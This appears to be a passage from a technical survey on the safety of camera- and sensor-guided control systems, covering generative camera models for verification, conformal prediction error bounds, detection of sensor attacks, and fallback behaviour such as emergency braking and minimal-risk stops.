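GUARDIAN works with images as they arrive, so it can't prove before a journey that the whole system will be safe. Such a proof has to cover every image the camera might take along the way, which requires a mathematical model of how the system's state determines the image. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) call the lack of such models a central challenge for camera-guided systems. In *NNLander-VeriF*, they add one for aircraft landing to the controller's neural network, so that existing verification tools can check both together.

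In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) instead train a second network to generate runway images from the aircraft's position and heading. Two further inputs account for variation between images taken in the same position. The verification tool analyses the generator and the controller as one network. As Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) point out in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Katz, Corso and colleagues make this feasible by reducing colour images of 200 by 360 pixels (216,000 numbers) to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels (128 numbers) and replacing the generator with a smaller network that imitates it.

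The extra inputs of such a generator have no direct physical meaning, so it's unclear which weather or lighting a proof over a range of them covers. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses physical quantities such as lighting instead. The paper studies a simulated car that has to stop before a stationary obstacle, and divides the car's starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. A cell counts as safe if the car stops in time from every state in it, for every image the camera model can produce.

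| Camera model | Verification method | GPU-hours | Safe cells | Unsafe cells | Unresolved cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale generator | Cai and colleagues | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Greyscale generator | Akinwande and colleagues | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour model with physical inputs | Akinwande and colleagues | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Most of the unsafe cells would be unsafe under any controller, because about 32 percent of the starting states are too close to the obstacle for the car to stop in time, even at its maximum deceleration of 7.9 m/s². Nearly all the unresolved cells in the last row have not been analysed yet.

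The colour result also required a simpler perception network than the original benchmark used. The original attention-based type estimated distance with an average error of 0.17 m, compared with 0.38 m for the simpler one. But in 10 GPU-hours, the researchers could verify only 10 cells with the attention-based network, compared with 120 with the simpler one. A designer may have to accept a less accurate network to get a proof.

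These proofs apply to a real car only if the camera model can produce every image that the real camera might take in a given state, or at least one that leads to the same control decision. Similarity on average does not guarantee this. On the taxiing task, the best model by Akinwande and colleagues has a root-mean-square pixel error of 0.032 on images it was not trained on. If both works scale pixels the same way, some pixels must differ by more than 0.021, the attacker's limit in GUARDIAN, even though the images are simulated.

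Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera it replaces. Training on real photographs would make the model more realistic, but the model would still represent only the variations its designer included. If it varies only the lighting and the weather, the proof does not cover a sticker on the obstacle or mud on the lens.

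## Perception error bounds estimated from data

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses measured perception errors to compute a bound on the next error that holds with a stated probability. It works with any perception system and needs no model of the camera or of how the errors are distributed. It does assume that the next case resembles the earlier ones in a precise sense.

### Ranking the errors

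Suppose engineers measure the gap to an obstacle in 99 separate test cases, compare each measurement with a trusted reference and sort the errors from smallest to largest. They want a bound that the next error exceeds with probability at most δ (here a probability, not a distance). Conformal prediction takes the error at rank

⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where n is the number of calibration cases and the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 99 and δ = 0.05 the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 1.8 m, the next one is at most 1.8 m with probability at least 95 percent.

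The proof only involves counting. The 99 old errors and the new one make 100 errors in total. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the old ones, its error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. At 95 of those ranks, it is no larger than the 95th smallest old error.

The condition that nothing sets the new case apart is called exchangeability, and it means that every order of the 100 cases is equally probable. Independent cases from the same mix of roads, weather and traffic are exchangeable, but a night-time case is not exchangeable with 99 daytime ones. Consecutive frames from one drive usually aren't exchangeable either, because neighbouring frames have similar errors.

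Small failure probabilities need a lot of data because the rank cannot be higher than n. A failure probability of 5 percent requires at least 19 cases. One in a million requires at least 999,999, and with that minimum the bound is the largest error among them. The 95 percent guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. With 99 independent cases, the true figure for one particular set varies around 95 percent with a standard deviation of about two percentage points, so a team could by chance get a bound that fails 8 percent of the time.

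In *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction* (2023), Yang, Pappas and colleagues combined conformal prediction with barrier functions for sensors whose random noise has an unknown distribution. The conformal bound replaces the assumed error limit in a condition like the measurement-robust one, so the braking vehicle would subtract 1.8 m from its measured gap.

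### One step and a whole run

At ten updates per second, a controller uses 100 estimates in ten seconds. If each has a 5 percent chance of exceeding the error bound, adding up the chances gives 500 percent, and any sum of 100 percent or more, which takes only 20 steps to reach, guarantees nothing. The real probability that at least one estimate exceeds the bound depends on how the errors are related. If they were independent, all 100 would stay within the bound only 0.6 percent of the time. If they rose and fell together, the figure could be close to 95 percent. Calibrating the bound for single steps doesn't measure how errors at different steps are related, so it can't show which case applies.

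One remedy is to divide the 5 percent among the steps, which leaves 0.05 percent for each step of a 100-step run. Each step then needs at least 1,999 calibration cases, and with exactly 1,999 the bound is the largest error among them. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) note in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* that this approach becomes too conservative to be practical as runs get longer.

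Treating a whole run as one case is usually better. The engineers record 99 runs of 100 steps and note the largest error in each. The 95th smallest of these 99 values bounds every error in a new run with probability at least 95 percent. The errors within a run can depend on each other in any way, because only the runs have to be exchangeable. However, the engineers have to record 99 complete runs instead of 99 images, and the bound covers only runs of the same length.

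### Different bounds for different states

A single bound for a whole run has to cover the largest error in that run, even if perception is accurate the rest of the time. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the states into regions and calibrates a separate bound for each, using the largest error each run produces in that region. With M regions, each bound is allowed a failure probability of δ/M, so the probabilities again sum to δ. In the paper's test, this meant adding at most seven probabilities instead of 90.

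The test used the mountain car, a standard simulated problem in which a weak car has to roll back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from images, while the controller received the true speed. The researchers used 500 runs to choose the regions and another 1,500 to calculate the bounds. Calculating the bounds from the first 500 runs would have understated the errors in new runs, because the regions were tailored to those 500. With seven regions and δ = 0.05, the bound for a region that every run visits is the 1,491st smallest of 1,500 errors.

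Waite and colleagues then calculated every position the car could reach if its errors stayed within the bounds. With one bound for the whole track, the range of possible positions was 0.939 at its widest, about half the track's length of 1.8. An earlier method that varies the bound over time reduced this maximum width to 0.225, and using a separate bound for each of seven regions reduced it to 0.115. The researchers split the starting positions into 200 small intervals and verified them in parallel. Computing time averaged about 17 minutes for the time-based method and 87 minutes for the region-based one.

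In the later study by Geng and colleagues, seven regions again gave tighter results than the time-based method, and the bounds held in 95.2 percent of 2,000 test runs. The verification took 256 hours instead of 48. Using only two regions gave worse results than every version of the time-based method, so the division has to be fine enough to separate accurate perception from poor perception.

The network in these tests was trained on sharp images, but the calibration and test images were blurred. The method still worked because the calibration runs included the blur. It can therefore handle a change between training and calibration if engineers have data from after the change. It does not account for changes after calibration, such as fog that was absent from the calibration runs or an attack on the camera.

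Suganda and Hu (2026), in *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems*, used regional error bounds in a running CBF filter. A simulated robot had to follow another and keep it in camera view. They used 450 runs to calibrate bounds for three regions, with failure chances of 1 percent near the edge of the view, 10 percent farther in and 45 percent in the middle. These add up to 56 percent, so the guaranteed probability that a run visiting all three regions has no failure is only 44 percent.

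In 100 trials the robot succeeded 95 times, compared with 4 when the controller ignored perception errors. With a single cautious bound for all states it succeeded 73 times, and most of the failures occurred because the filter had no solution. Suganda and Hu say the difference between 44 and 95 percent arises partly because a large error in the middle of the view rarely causes a violation.

Even the 44 percent is doubtful, because the proof assumes without showing that the filter keeps the tightened barrier above zero at the estimated state. That would follow if the estimate moved as the robot's equations predict, but the estimate also moves when the perception error changes, and this network outputs the other robot's bearing in jumps of about 4 degrees.

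### How the controller changes its own data

In both methods, the calibration runs must come from the controller that will later use the bound. This is hard to arrange because the controller's behaviour depends on the bound.

Suppose the braking vehicle's camera has an error below 1 m at gaps under 40 m and about 3 m at longer gaps. If 4 percent of the calibration images come from the longer gaps, the 95 percent error bound is below 1 m. The filter adds this bound as a margin, which keeps the vehicle farther back, so 10 percent of its images now come from beyond 40 m. The error exceeds the bound in all of those images. Recalibrating raises the bound to about 3 m, which keeps the vehicle even farther back and changes the mix of images again.

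*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2026) shows that this loop can make a safe system unsafe. The paper concerns errors in the dynamics model rather than in perception, but the circularity is the same. In its example, the state x must stay at or above zero. The designer's model is dx/dt = u, but the true dynamics are dx/dt = −(1 + x)u, so a positive input decreases x instead of increasing it.

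The calibration controller always applies a small negative input, which moves x away from the edge, and every run is safe. With the paper's numbers, the calibrated margin is about 1.34. A CBF filter with this margin requires an input of at least 1.34 − 0.5x. This lower bound is positive for every starting state between 0 and 1, so the filter drives the system out of the safe set. The example is artificial, since few designers would get the direction of an input wrong, but it shows that a margin measured under one controller need not be valid for another.

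### Conformal shielding

A shield is a safety filter for a system with a short list of possible actions. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) built one for a simulated robot that stood in for a taxiing aircraft. The robot had 15 possible states, combining five sideways positions with three headings, and could go left, right or straight ahead. For every state and action, a program calculated the chance of leaving the taxiway or turning too far within five steps, assuming the best possible choices after that action. The shield permits an action if this chance is at most λ.

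With conformal prediction, the perception network returns a set of states that contains the true state with a chosen probability, instead of a single state. The shield allows an action only if it permits that action in every state in the set. The earlier filters for compromised sensors apply the same rule to plausible states.

To calibrate the network, Scarbro and colleagues placed the robot at random points on the taxiway. A shielded robot does not visit points at random, so its images are not exchangeable with the calibration images. The researchers acknowledge this mismatch and suggest gathering new calibration data with the shield in operation and repeating the process, but they leave any guarantee for the imperfect network to future work.

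They do prove that, with perfect perception, a robot that starts in a safe state and never runs out of permitted actions fails within n steps with probability at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. Even this bound is weak over longer runs. With λ = 0.1, the strictest setting they tried, it is 96 percent for 30 steps.

The simulated system generally failed less often with the conformal sets than with a shield that used only the network's single prediction. At 95 percent coverage, it also completed more runs. At 99 and 99.5 percent, the sets became so large that the robot often had no action that was safe for every state in the set, and it got stuck. The failure and completion probabilities come from a model in which each prediction depends only on the robot's current state, so they don't account for a shadow that misleads the network for several images in a row.

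Conformal shielding therefore has no proven allowance for the distribution shift that the shield itself causes, and no one has established how large that allowance should be. The calibration data do not cover attacks either. The larger sets may still contain the true state for some false images, but the 95 percent figure does not indicate how many.

### A budget for changes to the controller

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues deal with the loop by updating the controller in rounds and limiting how much one update can increase the error. In each round they run the current controller, which has margin r, and calculate a conformal bound q from whole runs. They assume that changing the margin from r to r′ raises the largest error in a run by at most κ|r′ − r|. The next margin is the smallest r′ that satisfies

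r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|

Suppose the current margin is 2.0, the new runs give q = 1.5, and κ is 0.3. Lowering the margin to 1.5 could raise the error by 0.15 to 1.65, which would exceed the new margin. The rule gives a margin of about 1.62, because that change adds at most 0.12 to the 1.5.

The method also accounts for the chance that a particular calibration set is unrepresentative. To be 95 percent confident that the resulting bound covers 90 percent of new runs, it uses the 198th smallest of 200 calibration errors, while the ordinary rule would use the 181st.

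In one simulation, a robot crossed a maze of 17 round obstacles, and the target was to keep the model error within the margin in 90 percent of runs.

| Method | Runs with the error within the margin |
|---|---|
| Calibrate once | 66.8% |
| Recalibrate each round without a budget | 87.2% |
| Recalibrate each round with a budget | 99.8% |

The two simpler methods missed the target, as the theory predicts. But the robot stayed in the safe set in every run with all three methods, so the maze results are not evidence that the budget prevents accidents.

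Of the methods here, only this one proves anything about the shift caused by the controller. The designer sets the size of that shift through κ, which depends on how strongly the real system reacts to a change in the controller. A formula based on Lipschitz constants gives a safe value, but that value grows exponentially with the length of the run. The maze study used κ = 0.3, and the guarantee no longer holds if the true sensitivity is higher. The same approach could work for perception errors, but the designer would need a limit on how quickly a network's error changes from one state to the next. For a large network, such a limit may be too loose to use.

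The budget does not cover changes in the environment, and the distribution of starting states must stay the same. An attacker who falsifies a sensor changes the error without any update to the controller, so κ is unrelated to the size of the attack.

Other work tries to find a bound that holds whatever route the controller takes. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), a survey, describes a method for bounding the error everywhere that uses a finite grid of sample points and assumes that sensor readings and estimates change continuously. This assumption is questionable for cameras, since an image can change abruptly when a car comes out from behind a truck. In *Perceive With Confidence* (2025), Dixit, Mei and colleagues calibrate large pre-trained object detectors so that the guarantee still holds when the detector's output influences where the robot goes.

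### Unfamiliar measurements

These methods help little when the camera captures something missing from the calibration data. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) widens the margin whenever an input appears to differ from the network's training data. A separate program scores the uncertainty of each measurement. One version trains five copies of the network and measures how much their outputs disagree. Another, SCOD, uses a single network and compares its sensitivity to the new input with its sensitivity to the training data.

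Yun and Azizan find the largest ratio of actual error to uncertainty score in the calibration data. At run time they multiply this ratio by the current score and use the result as the error bound in a measurement-robust filter. If the largest ratio for the braking vehicle is 0.5 m per point, a score of 2 on a clear day gives a margin of 1 m. If fog raises the score to 10, the margin becomes 5 m.

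They tested the filter on a simulated model car with a lidar. Its network was trained on small round obstacles, then tested on squares, triangles and stars several times as large. Each row of the table covers 1,000 runs.

| Filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided | Distance error within the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBF | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% | – |
| ATOM-CBF with SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% | 20.6% of steps |
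| ATOM-CBF with five networks | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% | 70.3% of steps |

In a second simulation, a four-legged robot with a camera was trained on spheres in clear scenes and then tested with a cube in dense fog. The robot collided in 97 of 100 trials with the ordinary filter and in none with either version of ATOM-CBF.

The drop in collisions is large, but the margin often failed as an error bound, as the last column of the table shows. With SCOD, the distance error exceeded the margin in about four out of five steps. The car may have avoided collisions because its estimates of direction were better (within the margin in 54 percent of steps), because many errors were on the cautious side, or because the filter treated every obstacle as a full circle. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so it provides little evidence of safety in scenes where they don't apply.

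Yun and Azizan also make the calibration less strict by discarding the cases with unusual uncertainty scores, about 15 percent of the total for the car, before they calculate the worst-case ratio. If they keep those cases, the ratio for distance more than doubles and the car reaches its goal in only 28 percent of runs.

ATOM-CBF gives no probabilistic guarantee. Yun and Azizan deliberately left out the conformal percentage because it would be meaningless for data unlike the calibration set. In principle, the method responds to any unfamiliar input, and the uncertainty score, rather than the designer, determines how large a shift it allows for. This works as long as the score rises with the error. If an attacker finds an image that all five networks misread in the same way, the error will be large but the margin will be small. An attacker who only wants to stop the vehicle can show it an unfamiliar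 image to increase the margin. Yun and Azizan tested neither kind of attack.

### Deliberate attacks

The counting proof holds only if the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. An attacker tries to make that error the largest, so no percentage computed from the calibration set applies under attack.

This can happen even if nobody tampers with the camera or the image. Suppose the camera's error exceeds its 95 percent bound mainly when the sun is low and straight ahead. Someone who leaves an obstacle on a westbound road just before sunset has chosen conditions in which the bound will probably fail, even though the calibration was sound.

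Adding attacks to the calibration set gives limited protection. If 4 of the 99 cases are attacks with errors of 40 m, those errors take the top four ranks, and the bound is still an ordinary error. If 10 of the cases are attacks, the bound rises to 40 m. The guarantee then holds if future attacks are as common as those in the set and produce the same kind of errors, but attackers have no reason to meet these conditions.

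An error bound can cover an attack if the attacker has a known limit. Adversarially robust conformal prediction, which Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues apply to controller updates, enlarges the conformal bound by the most that an attack can increase the error. If an attack can add at most 3 m to the vehicle's error, a bound of 1.8 m becomes 4.8 m and still holds with 95 percent probability. For attacks that make small changes to every pixel, neural network verification could calculate the increase. But the limit on the pixel changes, like the eight-degree limit for the lidar, has to come from knowledge of what an attacker can do, not from calibration data.

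## Detection and fallback when an assumption fails

When a controller's fault model fails, its safety guarantee no longer holds, but it must still issue commands. Sometimes the controller can detect the failure from the sensor readings, for example when no group of sensors agrees, and switch to a fallback such as stopping or hovering. Whether the fallback keeps the machine safe depends on how much error built up before the controller detected the failure, and on what the fallback needs to work.

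### Residuals and alarms

A Kalman filter provides a simple test for bad readings. In the earlier example, the filter predicted a gap of 58 m and the radar read 59 m. The 1 m difference is called the residual, or innovation. A residual detector raises an alarm when the residual exceeds a threshold ν. Ordinary noise produces small residuals, but a sudden radar reading of 90 m would produce one of 32 m.

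Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets larger false readings pass. Suppose the vehicle's residuals normally follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the radar delivers ten readings per second, and the filter's gain is 0.3. A false reading 2 m above the prediction then adds 0.6 m to the estimated gap, and a series of such readings adds 6 m per second.

| Threshold (m) | Average time between false alarms | Fastest drift of the estimate without an alarm (m/s) |
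|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 37 seconds | 4.5 |
| 2.0 | 26 minutes | 6.0 |
| 2.5 | 2 days | 7.5 |
| 3.0 | 1.6 years | 9.0 |

False alarms become rare this quickly only because large residuals are very unlikely under a bell curve. Real residuals also grow in heavy rain or when the prediction is poor, so a detector in use would need a higher threshold to keep the same number of false alarms.

Averaging the residuals makes a steady drift easier to detect. If the residuals are independent, the mean of the last 100 has a standard deviation of only 0.05 m. This mean exceeds 0.25 m by chance as rarely as a single residual exceeds 2.5 m, and a 0.25 m threshold on it limits an undetected sustained drift to 0.75 m/s instead of 7.5 m/s. But the mean covers ten seconds of readings, so this detector can be slow to respond. In *Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters*, Arnström and Teixeira (2024) showed in simulation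 that undetected false data can make a CBF filter accept unsafe inputs. They proposed a complementary detector that checks whether the residuals keep pointing towards the inside of the safe set.

### The error an undetected attack can cause

A detector is useful even if it never raises an alarm, because an attacker who wants to stay undetected has to keep the false readings close to the predictions. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (Stafström, Arnström and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large the estimation error can become under this restriction, for a linear system in which the attacker controls every sensor.

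Let e be the true state minus the estimate. Without an attack, the error follows

de/dt = (A − KC)e + noise

Here A describes how an error develops if nothing corrects it, K is the filter's gain and C describes what the sensors measure. The term −KCe is the correction from the sensors. An attacker who controls every sensor removes this correction and substitutes a false residual a, so that

de/dt = Ae + noise − Ka, with ‖a‖ ≤ ν

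The error at any moment is then at most G₁ε + G₂ν, where ε is the limit on the noise. The factors G₁ and G₂ measure how strongly the system amplifies the noise and the false residual, respectively.

In the paper's example, ε is 0.5, G₁ is 9.97 and G₂ is 8.36. A threshold of 1.72 is just high enough to rule out false alarms. The error bound is 1.22 without an attack and 19.37 with one. About 5 of the 19.37 comes from the noise term and would remain even with a threshold of zero. Noise alone causes a larger error during an attack because the sensors no longer correct it.

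Stafström and colleagues then put both bounds into a robust CBF filter. With the bound of 1.22, the attack steered the system out of the safe set. With the bound of 19.37, the system stayed safe, but the margin is very large. The example uses h = −x₁ − x₂, so an error of 19.37 in both coordinates changes h by almost 39. The filter therefore pushes the estimated h up to about 39, although the simulation starts at h = 2.

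If the threshold is high enough to prevent all false alarms, the error bound under attack is never smaller than the normal bound and rarely equal to it. A designer who wants a smaller margin can lower the threshold. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated systems, lowering it by a quarter often added hardly any false alarms. Reducing the filter's gain also limits the attacker's influence, but it makes the filter respond more slowly to correct readings. On 100 random systems, gains chosen with attacks in mind brought the two bounds closer together than a Kalman filter did, but usually increased the error when there was no attack.

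The bound exists only if an uncorrected error shrinks by itself, as an error in the estimated temperature of a cooling tank does. An error in the braking vehicle's estimated gap stays the same until a sensor corrects it, so the table above gives a rate of drift rather than a maximum error. With a threshold of 2 m, the estimated gap could be 60 m too long after ten seconds. Stafström and colleagues suggest stabilizing such systems with a local controller, but the vehicle's controller would need a gap measurement that the attacker cannot reach.

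Another option is to widen the safety margin after each bad prediction, as Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) do in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*. However, their guarantee covers long-run averages, not any particular moment.

### Attack recovery for a drone's motors

Attack recovery uses an ordinary controller until a detector raises an alarm, then switches to a more cautious one. In *Control barrier function based attack-recovery with provable guarantees*, Garg, Sanfelice and Cardenas (2022) base both the alarm and the second controller on a barrier function. They assume that the attacker takes over some of the actuators, such as a drone's motor, and that the controller still knows the true state.

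The detector estimates how fast h is falling by comparing two values of h a short time τ apart. The error in this estimate is at most ητ/2, where η limits how quickly the rate of change can vary. Near the edge of the safe set, the detector raises an alarm if h may be falling faster than the CBF condition allows. It starts checking some distance inside the edge because, with any delay, a controller that reacts only at the edge would respond too late. The detector can raise false alarms and ignores attacks that don't threaten to push the system out of the safe set, but it does not miss an attack that would do so.

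After an alarm, the remaining actuators use a control law designed for the worst inputs the compromised actuators could apply. The detector cannot detect when an attack has ended, so the controller keeps using this law for the longest time an attack could last. The main theorem assumes that the remaining actuators are strong enough to keep the system safe whatever inputs the compromised ones apply.

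Garg and colleagues note that this assumption can be weaker if attacks are short. Suppose an attack can lower h by at most 2 m per second, whatever the controller does, and lasts at most 3 seconds. The system needs a margin of 6 m when the attack begins, and before the next attack it must regain whatever margin it lost. *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) applies a similar rule to networks of machines, where a larger starting margin allows a longer recovery time. The attacker decides how long an attack lasts and how soon the next one follows, so the designer needs a reason to believe that the limits on both will hold.

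In simulation, a drone had to hover at 5 m while an attacker repeatedly took over one of its four motors. Each attack lasted at most 0.934 seconds, with at least 2.238 seconds between attacks. The drone crashed without the detector but stayed close to 5 m with it, although it could no longer control which way it faced. An earlier controller that assumed a constant attack crashed the drone even without an attack, because the drone's starting state did not meet that controller's requirements. Garg, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Model-free neural fault detection and isolation for safe control*, later trained a neural network to find the failed actuator, but they did not cover sensor faults either.

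The 2022 method does not apply directly to sensor attacks because its detector calculates h from the state. If false readings make h look large and steady, the detector will not react. Garg and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.

### How long a vehicle can continue without trusted sensors

After a controller rejects a sensor, it can still predict the state from the last trusted reading. Suppose the braking vehicle loses its radar at a measured gap of 60 m, with an allowance of 2 m for error. Its speed sensor still works and reads 20 m/s, accurate to within 1 m/s. In the worst case, the gap is 58 m, the speed is 21 m/s and the stopping distance is 44.1 m. That leaves 13.9 m, so the vehicle must start full braking within 0.66 seconds. If it does, it can stop in time without radar, provided that the obstacle does not move.

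A detector that needs half a second to raise the alarm uses up most of this time. The calculation also assumes that the 60 m reading was correct. If false readings had increased the estimate by 12 m before the alarm, less than a tenth of a second would remain. The prediction should therefore start from a reading taken before the attack, but the alarm does not show when the attack began.

Several methods keep enforcing a CBF condition while readings are missing. In *Robust Safety-Critical Control for Systems with Sporadic Measurements and Dwell Time Constraints*, Breeden, Zaccarian and Panagou (2024) calculate how far the state could have moved since the last measurement and enforce safety for that whole range. They tested this on simulated satellites, which can go a long time between measurements. *Adaptive Deep Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2024) uses a learned model of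 the dynamics to predict the state until feedback returns. It assumes the controller knows the exact state when feedback stops.

Moving obstacles are harder to avoid because the area they could occupy grows while the vehicle can't see them. A pedestrian who walks at up to 2 m/s could be anywhere within 2 m of the last known position after one second, and within 10 m after five. In *Eyes-Closed Safety Kernels*, Laine, Chiu and Tomlin (2020) calculate all the places an unseen obstacle could reach, then find the states from which a vehicle can avoid every one of them. The vehicle has to stay within this set even while its sensors work, since they could fail at any moment. This makes it more cautious than a vehicle that can count on seeing the obstacle throughout.

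In an example from Laine and colleagues, a car with a top speed of 4 had to avoid another with a top speed of 3 for five seconds after losing sight of it. The faster car could escape from nearly every starting position, except when it was heading towards the other car and too close to turn away. In the model, the car can change speed instantly, so a real car would need more distance. Laine and colleagues also assume that the car detects the loss at once and still knows its own position and heading. A spoofed satellite receiver would violate the second assumption.

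### Emergency braking with false and missing objects

Most cars on the road have simpler safety controllers than these. An automatic emergency brake typically divides the gap by the closing speed to estimate the time to collision, and brakes hard when this time falls below a limit. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) tested such a brake together with adaptive cruise control in simulation. They imitated the effects of known attacks by altering the list of detected objects, without attacking a lidar.

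The six scenarios included highway following, stop-and-go traffic, vehicles cutting in and a parked vehicle that partly blocked the lane. In 720 runs without errors, the car made emergency stops only for real hazards. The same controllers often failed when objects disappeared, appeared or flickered.

| Error | Result |
|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead disappears for more than 0.4 s | Collision in 27.3% of highway runs |
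| Non-existent obstacle appears | Emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs |
| Distance overestimated by 20% | Braking 0.5 s late on average on the highway |
| Object appears and disappears between frames | Repeated braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs |

When the vehicle ahead reappeared, the brake treated it as a new object and restarted its assessment, even though the car had been tracking it a moment earlier. This delayed braking by 0.6 seconds. Detections of obstacles that did not exist caused needless braking, which created a risk of a collision from behind.

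Ganiuly and colleagues then added three safeguards that do not need access to the raw lidar data. Requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames before emergency braking cut false emergency stops by 63.7 percent. Limiting how abruptly the braking command could change eliminated the repeated braking and accelerating in 78.5 percent of affected runs. Slowing down whenever detections became unstable reduced the highway collision rate from 27.3 to 9.4 percent but lengthened journeys by 6.8 percent.

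These results are good evidence that a controller should remember recent detections, but the percentages depend on the errors the researchers chose. In nearly three quarters of the false stops, the non-existent obstacle lasted less than 0.3 seconds, and a three-frame rule is most likely to remove such brief errors. A false object that an attacker can maintain for several seconds would pass that rule. The baseline figures are also hard to reconcile. The brake was set to act at a time to collision of 1.2 seconds and acted in 6.1 percent of runs, yet the shortest time to collision in any run was 1.6 seconds.

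### The cost of waiting for confirmation

A rule that ignores brief false obstacles also delays braking for real ones. At ten frames per second, waiting for the third frame delays braking by 0.2 seconds, during which a vehicle at 20 m/s covers 4 m. If the vehicle first detects the obstacle at 40 m, the shortest distance in which it can stop, it starts braking at 36 m and hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s.

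Unreliable detections make the delay much longer. Suppose the software detects a real obstacle in half of all frames, independently in each frame. It then takes two frames on average to detect the obstacle once, but 14 to detect it three times in a row. The vehicle travels 24 m in the extra 1.2 seconds. Such gaps can come from fog or from an attack that hides some of the points. Accepting three detections among the last six frames would shorten the delay, but would also let more false obstacles through.

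A deliberate braking delay played a part in a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle hit a pedestrian who was crossing the road. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official US investigation report, describes the crash. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the system determined about a second before impact that it could not avoid a collision. A feature called "action suppression", which Uber's engineers had added to prevent extreme manoeuvres after false alarms, then held back braking for one second while the system alerted the human driver. The driver began to brake only after the impact.

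Braking during that second would have reduced the impact speed but not prevented the crash. For the vehicle in the running example, full braking from 20 m away lowers the impact speed from 20 to 14.1 m/s. The Uber crash shows how a remedy for false alarms can disable a safety function when the alarm is real, although it involved no attack and the suppression was not its only cause. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency brake.

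A controller can brake gently at the first detection and fully after the third. A false obstacle then causes a small loss of speed instead of an emergency stop, and if the obstacle is real, the vehicle is already slowing while it waits for confirmation. An attacker who can create false obstacles repeatedly could still keep the vehicle slow.

### Where a stopped vehicle is safe

For automated road vehicles, a minimal risk condition is the state a vehicle should reach after a serious fault. To reach it, the vehicle usually slows down, pulls over if it can, stops and turns on its hazard lights. Stopping removes the risk that the vehicle drives into something, but it can create other risks.

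*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects incidents in which stopped vehicles caused problems. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked its narrow streets. During a storm in Austin in 2024, several vehicles pulled over where they partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In Austin in 2026, an automated vehicle reportedly blocked an ambulance on its way to a fatal shooting. Such problems recur, but the collection can't be used to estimate how often a stop makes matters worse, because nobody reports the stops that cause no trouble.

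*Automated vehicles* (2026) rates the risk on a motorway's hard shoulder as only slightly above the acceptable level, so an operator can leave the vehicle there while deciding what to do. If the vehicle stops in a traffic lane, the operator must decide more quickly whether to move it slowly to the shoulder, which may itself be too dangerous. The paper criticizes designs that assume the problem is over once the vehicle stops.

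Choosing where to stop also requires perception. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre performed without assessing the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre. A vehicle that stops because its camera and lidar may be unreliable might be unable to make this assessment. It can brake in its lane with little information, but pulling over means crossing space that may contain a cyclist. One solution is to keep updating the choice of stopping place while the sensors work, and to use the latest choice after an alarm. This choice soon becomes outdated if other road users are moving.

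### Fallbacks that need working sensors

The drone that commanded zero velocity when its filter had no solution needed a velocity estimate to hold its position. Without one, a drone drifts with the wind. In December 2019, a DJI M600 Pro was surveying a building site in northern England when a GPS-compass error made it revert to a mode that required manual control. According to the AAIB, the UK's air accident investigator, the pilot and observer lost sight of the drone before they realized it was not responding to the return-home command. It drifted beyond a line of trees and hit the roof of a house, but no one was injured.

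Automatic landing can fail too. The AAIB also investigated a drone that took off in London in January 2018 in winds above its rated limit and could not hold its position. When it tried to return home and land automatically, it triggered a software error, began to land in the wrong place and hit a tree. Neither accident involved an attack, but both drones got into difficulty because of how they responded to an abnormal situation. Engineers therefore have to test a fallback in the conditions that trigger it, such as strong wind or a failed compass.

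Factory machines can usually fall back on cutting the power, but a walking robot needs active control even to stand still. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* that a humanoid without power falls over, which is itself a hazard. In their test cell, a light curtain detects when a person enters, and a safety controller orders the robot to stop and keep its balance. Established standards cover the light curtain and the controller. In a comparable certified system, the part that processes the stop signal fails dangerously about five times in a billion hours. Ding and colleagues have no such figure for the robot's balancing software, which runs on a computer without a safety rating. If the robot's motion-sensor data were false, both its normal controller and its fallback could fail.

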